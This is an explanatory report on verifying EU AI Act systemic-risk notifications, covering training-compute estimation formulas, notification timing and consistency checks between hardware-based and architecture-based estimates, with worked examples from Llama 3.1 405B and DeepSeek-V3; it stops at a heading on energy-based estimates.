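# Verifying EU AI Act systemic-risk notifications without reports from cloud providers

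## The duty to notify and the records that could confirm it

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V deals with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which can carry out many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The Act places extra duties on the developers of the most advanced of these models because a failure or misuse of such a model could do damage across the whole EU market, a danger the Act calls systemic risk. A developer with such a model has to notify the European Commission, and the usual trigger is the amount of computation used to train it.

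The developer itself calculates how much compute it used to train the model. Many developers rent the machines from cloud companies, whose records could show whether the figure is plausible. The Act does not oblige cloud companies to send those records to anyone, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has no second record to check the declaration against. Verifying a declaration, or detecting that a developer failed to send one, therefore requires other evidence.

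### Why the law counts operations

Computers train an AI model by performing many additions and multiplications. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole of training is the model's training compute. The threshold in the Act is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. An AI chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second (FLOP/s) would need almost 800 years to reach it, while ten thousand such chips would need about 29 days.

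Regulators care about total training compute because it tends to rise with capability. It is typically proportional to the size of a model multiplied by the number of examples the model learns from, so a single threshold can account for both, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), reproduces data on 231 language models in which larger training runs are associated with lower error in predicting text. The study also gives practical reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can test capability only once there is a model to test. Compute costs money, so a threshold falls mainly on companies with large resources. Outsiders, including compute providers,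 could also check the figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets, but this helps little unless an outsider with access to the records is willing or obliged to check.

Training compute predicts capability less well than it used to. Erben and colleagues note that work after the main training phase can sharply improve particular skills with relatively little compute, that some newer models gain ability from computation done while answering, and that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model in the later stages of training. The Commission also calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The shift makes verification harder too, because if training has several stages, perhaps on different machines, a complete count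 of compute has to draw on more records.

### What Articles 51 and 52 require

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This is hard to establish for a model still in training, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities once the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act's recitals count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data toward this total, along with the main training run.

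Under Article 52(1), the presumption triggers a duty to notify. The developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will (*Article 52*, European Commission online edition). Because developers reserve their computers well in advance, many notifications should arrive before training has finished, and some before it has begun. A developer may argue in the notification that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The developer must show this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

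The notification must contain the information necessary to demonstrate that the condition is met. In its non-binding guidelines on how it intends to enforce the Act, the European Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. On its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the Commission directs developers to file the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform. Erben and colleagues had recommended a fuller notification that included the duration of training, the number and type of chips, the share of their peak speed that the developer expected to achieve, and the basic design of the model. An official could redo the calculation with those inputs, but all of them would still be statements by the developer.

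### Who owes the duty, and who does not

The Act calls the party that must notify a "provider". "Model provider" is clearer, since cloud companies are also called providers. A model provider is a company, based in any country, that develops a general-purpose model or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. In one example in the European Commission's guidelines, company A has company B develop a model and then markets it, and A is the provider. The company that must notify may therefore have to ask a contractor for the figures.

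A company that rents out or operates chips (a compute provider) does not become a model provider by doing so, because the legal definition depends on developing a model and bringing it to market. In the guidelines' example of a company that hosts someone else's model in an online repository, the duty also stays with the developer. Chapter V of the Act does not require compute providers to report training runs, and Article 91 empowers the Commission to demand information from model providers. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the present Act provides legal authority to obtain data from cloud companies or make them check their customers' identities. They expect that access to cloud data may need new legislation or the companies' voluntary cooperation.

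Some companies both develop models and provide the compute to train them. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, on chips it designed. Requiring such a company to report as a compute provider would produce a second document but no independent evidence, because the records belong to the company whose declaration is being checked.

### Three sets of records

Suppose a developer rents ten thousand chips for 29 days and runs them at the speed assumed above. The run uses almost exactly 10^25 FLOP and leaves traces in three places.

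The developer's own logs are the most detailed records. Training software usually records how many steps the run has taken, how much data the model has processed, how many chips are working and how fast. These figures, together with the model's dimensions, are enough to calculate the number of operations directly. Only the developer can also say which of its many jobs contributed to the model it eventually released. Part of this information goes into the technical documentation that model providers must keep and give to the AI Office on request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation covers computational resources and energy consumption. However, a company that wanted to mislead the AI Office would itself be choosing what to log and what to hand over.

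The compute provider holds billing and monitoring data. Cloud companies usually charge by the chip-hour, one chip reserved or running for one hour, and the bill for this run would show roughly seven million chip-hours. Monitoring data can also show how busy the chips were and when they failed. Cloud companies can collect all of this without looking inside their customers' work, and Erben and colleagues think such metadata could support an estimate of a training run's size. But a bill does not identify the model, and it may include hours when rented chips stood idle. If a developer spreads its training over several cloud companies, each holds only part of the record.

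Electricity data are another step removed, because the site operator and its power supplier hold them. The site operator may not be the compute provider, which often leases space in another firm's building. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run takes about 14 megawatts for a month, so a site that drew 5 megawatts could not have hosted it. High consumption is much weaker evidence that the run took place, because the monthly total would be the same if the chips had trained four smaller models or spent the time answering users' questions.

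Even if these records were all accurate, they would not match. The European Commission lets developers leave certain work out of the count, including safety evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data, all of which uses chips and electricity. A cloud bill for twice the declared compute is therefore a reason to ask questions, but far from proof that the declaration is wrong. The bill and the meter readings are most useful for setting limits on what could have happened at a given site. The developer's logs are still needed to work out how much of that activity legally counts towards one model.

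### Under-reporting and undeclared models

Erben and colleagues separate two tasks for a verifier, which are checking the amounts of compute that developers declare and detecting training runs that they never declared. The first task addresses under-reporting, where a model provider declares less compute than it used. The second addresses undeclared models, which exceed the threshold without anyone having notified the AI Office. In a case of under-reporting, the AI Office has a figure and a method to test, but with an undeclared model it must first find a reason to suspect that a notification is missing.

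Model providers avoid a good deal of work if their models stay out of the systemic-risk class. Providers of models in the class must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission also publishes a list of these models. Open-source developers have a further reason to keep their models out of the class. According to the Commission's FAQ, they can be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, from preparing documentation for companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They lose all of these exemptions once the model is classified as posing a systemic risk.

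A company's incentive to under-report training compute is greatest when the true figure is just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but records 9 × 10^24 would appear to have no duty to notify, and the model would go undeclared. An honest developer could also fail to declare a model because it estimated the compute poorly. Far above the threshold, under-reporting usually brings little benefit. The duties do not grow with compute, so a company that has notified a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP would gain little by reporting 5 × 10^25 instead. The exception is a company that contests the classification, because the European Commission has said that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold when judging whether it is among the most advanced.

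Undeclared models are rarely secret, because the duties apply to models on the EU market, but there is usually no reliable figure for their compute. The exceptions are models still in training and models that a company uses only internally, which count as placed on the market if they are essential to a service for others. A large training run with no notification is not a breach in itself, because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer may keep a model out of the EU altogether.

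*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what model providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about compute use.

### When the duties took effect

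The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers that were then training or planning a systemic-risk model for later release in the EU had two weeks to notify the Commission. During the first year, the Commission could take decisions under Article 52, including designating a model that nobody had notified, but its powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026. It first used these powers later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not mention training compute.

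Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. By then, the logs and cloud records of a model trained in early 2024 will be more than three years old, and the Act gives the compute provider no reason to keep its records for the AI Office.

### Is the threshold still 10^25?

The compute threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations, although the Commission has had it under review. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. In May, the European Commission's *General-purpose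 AI obligations under the AI Act* page still described the threshold as "currently under review". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended other parts of the Act, but the European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July and still online in late November, gives 10^25 and marks no change. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, by a delegated act under Article 51(3).

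Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26. They think the current threshold captures too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a compute threshold works best when it covers only the ten or twenty most advanced. They also acknowledge that a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient, which is a reason to lower it.

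The choice of threshold would change the verifier's job considerably. At 10^26, the smallest run that reached the threshold would occupy 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example for the same 29 days, and few sites or cloud companies could host it. At 10^25, it occupies 10,000, and Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to cross that threshold within months.

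## Estimating training compute and knowing when to notify

In an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission explains how developers should estimate training compute, and a verifier has to use the same method. The Commission can amend the guidelines as technology changes. In May 2026, its official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered only the version of 18 July 2025.

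### What counts towards the total

For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute means the operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For the systemic-risk test, however, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

Most of the compute usually goes into pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Synthetic data are training examples that a model produced. The annex lists some work that developers may leave out of the estimate, and the Commission warns that this list may change.

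| Work | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Training other models whose parameters go into the final model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
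| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during training | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |
| Evaluations, exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. Producing an example can take far more compute than learning from it. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Many language models now learn in a similar way, by generating answers and receiving rewards for good ones. On a plain reading, those answers are private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them counts, although the annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name.

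Some of the exclusions could let developers lower their compute totals. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data, but a developer could apparently also exclude the compute for synthetic data it generated and published itself. Distillation allows larger reductions. A company with a parent model trained using 5 × 10^25 FLOP can train a smaller model to imitate it and count none of the parent's training compute towards the smaller model's total. It would still have to count the compute used by the parent to generate private training examples for the smaller model.

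Unlike the Commission, Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any synthetic data that other developers could reuse, whether public or private, though they acknowledge that recital 111 of the Act names synthetic data generation among the activities to include. They also differ from the Commission on models assembled from existing ones. If a developer combined five models of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for any given piece of text, the guidelines would put the total at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more, while Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier therefore needs to know which stages a developer included to interpret the total.

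Some compute is hard even for an honest developer to count. A developer that buys synthetic text generated by another company's closed model should include the operations used to generate the text, but it doesn't know the model's size or which chips the model ran on. The Commission accepts approximations in these cases if the developer describes them.

### The two formulas

The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

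C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the developer uses several types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

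A chip's peak speed is higher when it works with less precise numbers. According to Erben and colleagues, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles it. The European Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision, so H has to be the peak speed for the number format the developer actually used. If a verifier assumed 16-bit training when the developer had used 8-bit, the estimate would be about half the true figure, given the same utilisation. Utilisation is usually the least certain input. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or earlier results, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models.

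The architecture-based estimate starts from the calculations that the model's design requires. In a forward pass, the model processes an example and makes its predictions. In the backward pass that follows, the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. The general formula multiplies the number of these paired passes by the operations in each pair. For large language models of the "dense" type, which use every parameter for every piece of text, the annex gives a shortcut:

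C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model processes during training. Repeated tokens count each time. In one of the Commission's examples, a model processes 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The factor of 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Generating synthetic data needs only forward passes, so its factor is about 2. For a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues count only the parameters active for each token. By that method, a model with a trillion parameters, of which 110 billion are active at a time, uses about as much compute per token as a dense model with 110 billion parameters.

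### One run on both sides of the threshold

Suppose a developer plans to rent 5,000 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, for 60 days. The European Commission uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for this chip in one of its examples, and the developer expects 40% utilisation. Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, so the hardware-based estimate is:

5,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

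The planned model is dense, with 110 billion parameters, and the developer has 15 trillion tokens of training data. The architecture-based estimate is:

6 × 1.1 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware-based figure is about 3% above the threshold and the architecture-based figure is 1% below it, even though the developer has made no mistake and has been honest. At 40% utilisation, the chips would process 15 trillion tokens in just under 58 days, so the hardware-based figure includes two days for which the developer has planned no data. If the run takes the full 60 days, utilisation must be 38.6%. No developer can forecast utilisation that precisely before training starts. A cloud bill would not show which figure is right either, since 7.2 million chip-hours fit both.

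Other reasonable assumptions change the result further. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its examples, which would put this run at 1.28 × 10^25. The shortcut formula also omits some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 from the shortcut with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference they put at about 6%. A 6% correction would raise the architecture-based estimate here to 1.05 × 10^25. The guidelines restrict the shortcut to models whose parameters far outnumber one twelfth of the tokens they can take in at once, but any model near the threshold easily passes that test, so it doesn't identify cases where long texts make the shortcut less accurate.

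Both estimates also cover only pre-training. The lower one leaves the developer 10^23 FLOP below the threshold, enough to fine-tune the whole model on about 150 billion tokens or to generate about 450 billion tokens of private synthetic data, but not both. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and the same proportion here would use nearly all of what remains. If later training made up 20% of the total, as in the estimate for DeepSeek's R1, the total would reach 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer should therefore expect to cross the threshold whichever formula it uses, unless it plans very little further training.

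### What the 30% margin allows

The European Commission lets developers use either method, or another one, as long as they judge the estimate to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The hardware-based estimate of 1.03 × 10^25 allows for a true value between about 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.33 × 10^25. For the architecture-based estimate, the range is 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.29 × 10^25. Both ranges include the threshold, as does the range for any estimate between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. An estimate in that band can therefore meet the accuracy requirement and still fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

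The 30% margin sets how accurate an estimate should be. It does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25 or entitle a developer to subtract 30% from its estimate. The Commission introduced the margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training is complete, and it expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty. Even 30% may be hard to achieve. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which both estimates were available, and the results differed by an average factor of 1.4. Comparing the methods can help test a developer's honesty, but the gap of less than 4% in the invented run is far too small to suggest anything improper.

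If the developer's central estimate meets the threshold, it should notify the Commission. If the estimate falls short, the developer should closely monitor its actual and expected compute during training and for as long as the model is in development or use. For example, a developer with an estimate of 1.03 × 10^25 would have to notify, while one with an estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 could begin training without notifying.

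The guidelines contain no rule for a developer that has both figures. The safer reading is that it should notify, because the Commission also expects notification when a developer can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. An estimate 1% below the threshold, with a possible error of 30%, seems to fit that description. The notification would look odd, because 1.03 × 10^25 rounded to the two significant figures that the Commission asks for is 1.0 × 10^25, the threshold itself.

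Erben and colleagues proposed that developers report both estimates instead of choosing a method. The geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) would determine whether the model had crossed the threshold. For the invented run, this gives 1.01 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. An annex to the study names the harmonic mean instead, which gives almost the same result. They also suggested that developers need not track in detail any techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute. This would be risky near the threshold, since 20% of the invented run is about twenty times its margin of 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines contain neither rule.

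### When it "becomes known" that a model will cross

At the planned speed, the hypothetical run would pass 10^25 FLOP on day 59. If the two-week notification period started only at that point, the notification could arrive almost two weeks after training had ended. Article 52 avoids this by also starting the period when it "becomes known" that the model will cross the threshold. Recital 112 of the Act justifies this by the "upfront allocation of compute resources".

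The European Commission concludes from the recital that developers should estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate meets the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. A developer that made such an estimate ten days before training would have to notify by the fourth day of the run, when it would have used about 7% of the planned compute.

A developer whose first estimate was below the threshold may learn later that the run will cross it. Suppose it decided halfway through the run to use 15.2 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The architecture-based estimate would rise to just over 10^25, and the two-week notification period would start with that decision. To check whether the notification was late, a verifier would need the internal documents that recorded the decision.

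Erben and colleagues describe six points in development at which a company knows progressively more about its final compute.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate size of the model, maximum compute available | Very high uncertainty |
| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model design, rough parameter count, amount of data | Compute estimate still uncertain |
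| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Results of smaller trial runs, tested design | Method may still change |
| 4. Commitment of pre-training resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips | Regulator has little time to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Developer has already committed large resources |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final compute | Too late for prevention |

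Erben and colleagues recommend notification at point 4, when the developer has committed the chips but has not yet spent most of the compute. By then the developer should have the figures for the fuller notification they recommend. The study is inconsistent about when this point falls. Its table gives days to two weeks before training, while its summary gives one to three weeks in one passage and three to four in another. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they had little public information about how developers work, so the commitment of chips is a better test of when a company knew than any fixed number of weeks.

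For the largest models, however, point 4 may be too late. A company that plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still cross the threshold if its estimate were four times too high. It may therefore know at the design stage, one to three months before training, that it will have to notify. Only a company close to the threshold needs trial runs and a final configuration to know whether it will cross it.

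Early notification also means the AI Office receives a forecast of training compute. Chips fail, and developers extend runs or stop them early, so the final compute may differ from the figure in an honest notification. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to send a more detailed submission after training and another once the model was final. The notification rules in the guidelines do not require a second figure after training, so a verifier who wants the final total will have to look for it in the technical documentation.

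### Continuous training and large post-training

These rules work best when a developer trains a model once, with a clear start and end. Some developers may instead update a model continuously, adding compute over months or years. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run begins, including work after release, as part of the same model's life. A new name or version number therefore does not reset the compute count, though a new pre-training run would start another model.

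If a company releases a model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 4 × 10^23 for each monthly update, the model crosses the threshold with the eighth update. The guidelines require the company to monitor the total throughout, but recital 111 refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", so a company could argue that updates after release do not count. The guidelines contain the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

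It is also harder to tell when such a company knew it would cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that a company should notify when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a defined period. Under this approach, if the company in the example planned a year of updates, it would have to notify before the first one. If it approved each update separately, it could say it did not know until it approved the eighth, unless its budgets or plans showed otherwise.

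Large amounts of post-training, the work that follows pre-training, cause a different timing problem. The developer already has a design and a working model, so it may skip the design stage and some of the trial runs. Suppose it adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a model at 8.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. On the 5,000 chips of the earlier example, at the same utilisation, the extra training would take about 12 days. The developer could decide to do the training and finish it before the two-week notification period ended. The Act requires notification "without delay", but the AI Office would still be unlikely to have any time to prepare.

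### Modifying another company's model

Companies often adapt models that others have trained. The European Commission regards the company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the compute that went into the original as an indication of such a change. If the original was a systemic-risk model and the modification exceeds this threshold, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company that modified it must notify. The Commission expects such cases to be exceptional.

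The limit is relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. If a company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines replace the one-third rule with a fixed amount. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the amount above which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with the consultation draft, records an earlier proposal of 10^22 for the general-purpose threshold.

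Because of the fixed amounts, whether a company must notify can depend on what it knows about the original model. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and another company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it. If the second company knows the original figure, its limit is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and it has no duty to notify. If it neither knows the figure nor can estimate it, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and it has to notify. To verify such a case, the AI Office would have to establish both what the second company knew about the original model and how much compute it used for the modification.

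The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose company A releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and company B independently adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but A's training remains below the threshold, and B does not become a provider under the indicative test because it used less than a third of A's compute. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would add the two companies' compute together and expect a notification once it was reasonably certain that the sum would cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, the Commission could still decide that B's changes were significant despite the smaller amount of compute, or designate the model based on its capabilities or impact.

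## Checking a notification against the model provider's own documents

The AI Office can check a declared compute figure against the developer's other documents. It can calculate the compute once from the model's size and the amount of training data, and again from the chips used and the training time, then see whether the results agree. This check needs no cloud records. It can expose mistakes and careless lies, but a developer that alters all its figures to match will pass.

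### What the file contains

A verifier can check little from a notification alone, because the European Commission's guidelines call for an estimate and a method but not a list of the estimate's inputs. Most of these inputs are in the technical documentation. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires it to cover at least the model's architecture and number of parameters, the amount of training data, the training compute and training time, the main design choices, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of systemic-risk models must also describe their evaluations and adversarial testing, but this is little help in counting operations.

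The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, includes a *Model Documentation Form* that specifies a unit and a minimum precision for each quantity. Developers keep the completed form and give items from it to the AI Office only on request.

The form leaves out some inputs that a verifier needs. The fuller notification that Erben and colleagues proposed for the JRC would supply most of them.

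| Input | Documentation form | Proposed fuller notification |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip-days for each type, to at least one significant figure | Number and type for each phase of training |
| Training time | Days, to at least one significant figure | Shortest and longest planned duration |
| Utilisation | No field | Expected value for each phase |
| Number format | No field | Yes |
| Parameters | Total, to at least two significant figures | Model architecture |
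| Training data | Tokens or other units, to at least two significant figures | Size of the dataset |
| Training compute | FLOP, to at least two significant figures, with the method | Method and assumptions behind the estimate |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, or "N/A" | Not listed |

Erben and colleagues would also have developers supply evidence from their trial runs, their expected hardware failure rate, and a timeline with milestones and a completion date. If training spans several sites, the developer might have to describe the network between them. Ideally, the developer would write out a formula for each phase and link every number in it to a document. Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes.

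Missing fields and rounding both matter most near the threshold. The hypothetical run of 5,000 H100s over 60 days comes to 300,000 chip-days, which the developer could enter as 3 × 10^5. Any figure from 250,000 to 350,000 would round to the same entry. At 40% utilisation, that range corresponds to between 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a verifier could not tell from the entry whether the run exceeded 10^25.

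A detailed notification would also put the developer's account on record early. If a company forecast 5,000 chips before training and documented 2,450 afterwards, it would have to explain the difference. This helps only with companies that notify, because a developer that declares less than 10^25 FLOP from the start never files a forecast.

### How closely the estimates should agree

Erben and colleagues call the comparison of separate estimates "concordance". In a concordance check, the verifier calculates one figure from the parameters and tokens and another from the chips and hours, then compares both with the declared total. The form has no field for utilisation, so unless the developer states it when describing its method, the verifier has to assume a value or work out what value would make the two sides agree:

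U = 6 × P × D / (N × L × H)

This calculation divides the architecture-based compute estimate for a dense language model by the compute the chips could have done at full speed for the whole period. A result above 100% is physically impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. A result below the usual 20% to 60% could mean that the chips stood idle for long periods or did training that is missing from the file.

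Utilisation varies widely between honest developers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports an average of 5.58 × 10^14 FLOP/s on each H100, or 56% of peak speed. It also cites an engineering handbook's estimate that even the matrix multiplications that make up most of training can reach only about 80% of the official peak. The study's runs used 128 chips, and it is usually harder to keep thousands of chips equally busy. But a verifier could not rule out either 35% or 56% for the invented run, and the hardware-based estimate is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP at the lower rate and 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP at the higher.

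The European Commission's 30% margin, one of three tolerances in the guidance, applies to each estimate separately. It sets no explicit limit on the gap between two estimates, but two estimates of the same run that both stay within the margin can differ by at most a factor of 1.3 / 0.7, or about 1.9.

That is close to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that honest hardware-based and architecture-based estimates usually differ by no more than this factor. They treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, and they treat any mismatch between the estimates and other information the developer has disclosed the same way. They set no rule for gaps between two and ten, but note that a regulator could ask for a more detailed justification.

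A tenfold gap between the two estimates is too lenient as the only test. Suppose a developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and described the model and its data truthfully, but understated the number of chips until the hardware-based estimate fell to 9 × 10^24. The estimates would differ by only a factor of 5.6, although one of them is five times the threshold. It makes more sense to ask for an explanation once they differ by more than a factor of two. Checking the implied utilisation may settle the matter sooner. If the developer had assumed 40% utilisation for its false estimate, the implied figure would be more than 200%, which is impossible.

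### Two models with published figures

Few developers publish both sides of the calculation. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek did for V3, the model it used to build R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) |
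|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.664 million (H800) |
| Parameters active for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Architecture-based estimate | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Maximum at 16-bit peak speed | 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Implied utilisation | 35% | 35% |

Meta's model card gives the chip-hours for Llama, and Meta's technical report gives the token count, 15.6 trillion. The same token count follows from Erben and colleagues' shortcut estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the model. They put the cluster at 16,384 H100s. A cluster that size would need 78 days to accumulate 30.84 million chip-hours, which is a normal length for a large run.

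Nvidia's benchmarking instructions for the same model, a source outside Meta, give 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one training pass over 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the shortcut formula gives. At that rate the whole run would take 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the JRC study's detailed estimate of 4.06 × 10^25, and the implied utilisation would rise to 38%. Nvidia's figure helps to confirm the operations per token, but not how many tokens Meta used.

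Meta reported utilisation of about 40% for the main phase of pre-training, and using that figure makes the two sides separate estimates. The hardware-based estimate is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16% above the shortcut and 8% above the detailed calculation. One likely reason for the gap is that the chip-hours include restarts and other periods when the chips worked more slowly. Meta's figures agree within all of the tolerances.

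Without a stated utilisation, this check would have been much weaker. If a verifier accepted any utilisation from 20% to 60%, Meta's chip-hours would have been consistent with any token count from 9 trillion to 27 trillion.

DeepSeek itself reported the chip-hours, active parameters and tokens for DeepSeek-V3. These figures are consistent with the 2,048-chip cluster mentioned by Erben and colleagues, which would need 54 days to run 2.664 million chip-hours. On these figures, pre-training used a third of the threshold compute, so V3 would not have triggered a notification unless later training used twice as much compute as pre-training.

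The 35% utilisation figure for V3 assumes the chips' 16-bit peak speed, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia puts the H100's 8-bit peak at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice the 16-bit figure. Using the 8-bit peak lowers implied utilisation to 17%, slightly below the usual range, which might lead a verifier to wrongly suspect hidden training. A verifier who had only the chip-hours could make a larger error. Using the 8-bit peak and the European Commission's assumed 50% utilisation, they would calculate 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times the architecture-based estimate and just below the threshold. When a run mixes formats, the verifier needs to know how much of the work used each one.

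V3 also shows why the form should include active parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters in total, and developers enter the total on the form. A verifier who put 671 billion into the shortcut formula would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times the estimate from active parameters. That exceeds the tenfold limit, so an honest developer would appear to be in breach. The implied utilisation of more than 600% would show that an input was wrong, but not which one. A developer may give the active count in its description of the design, but the form does not specifically require it.

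### Energy as a third estimate

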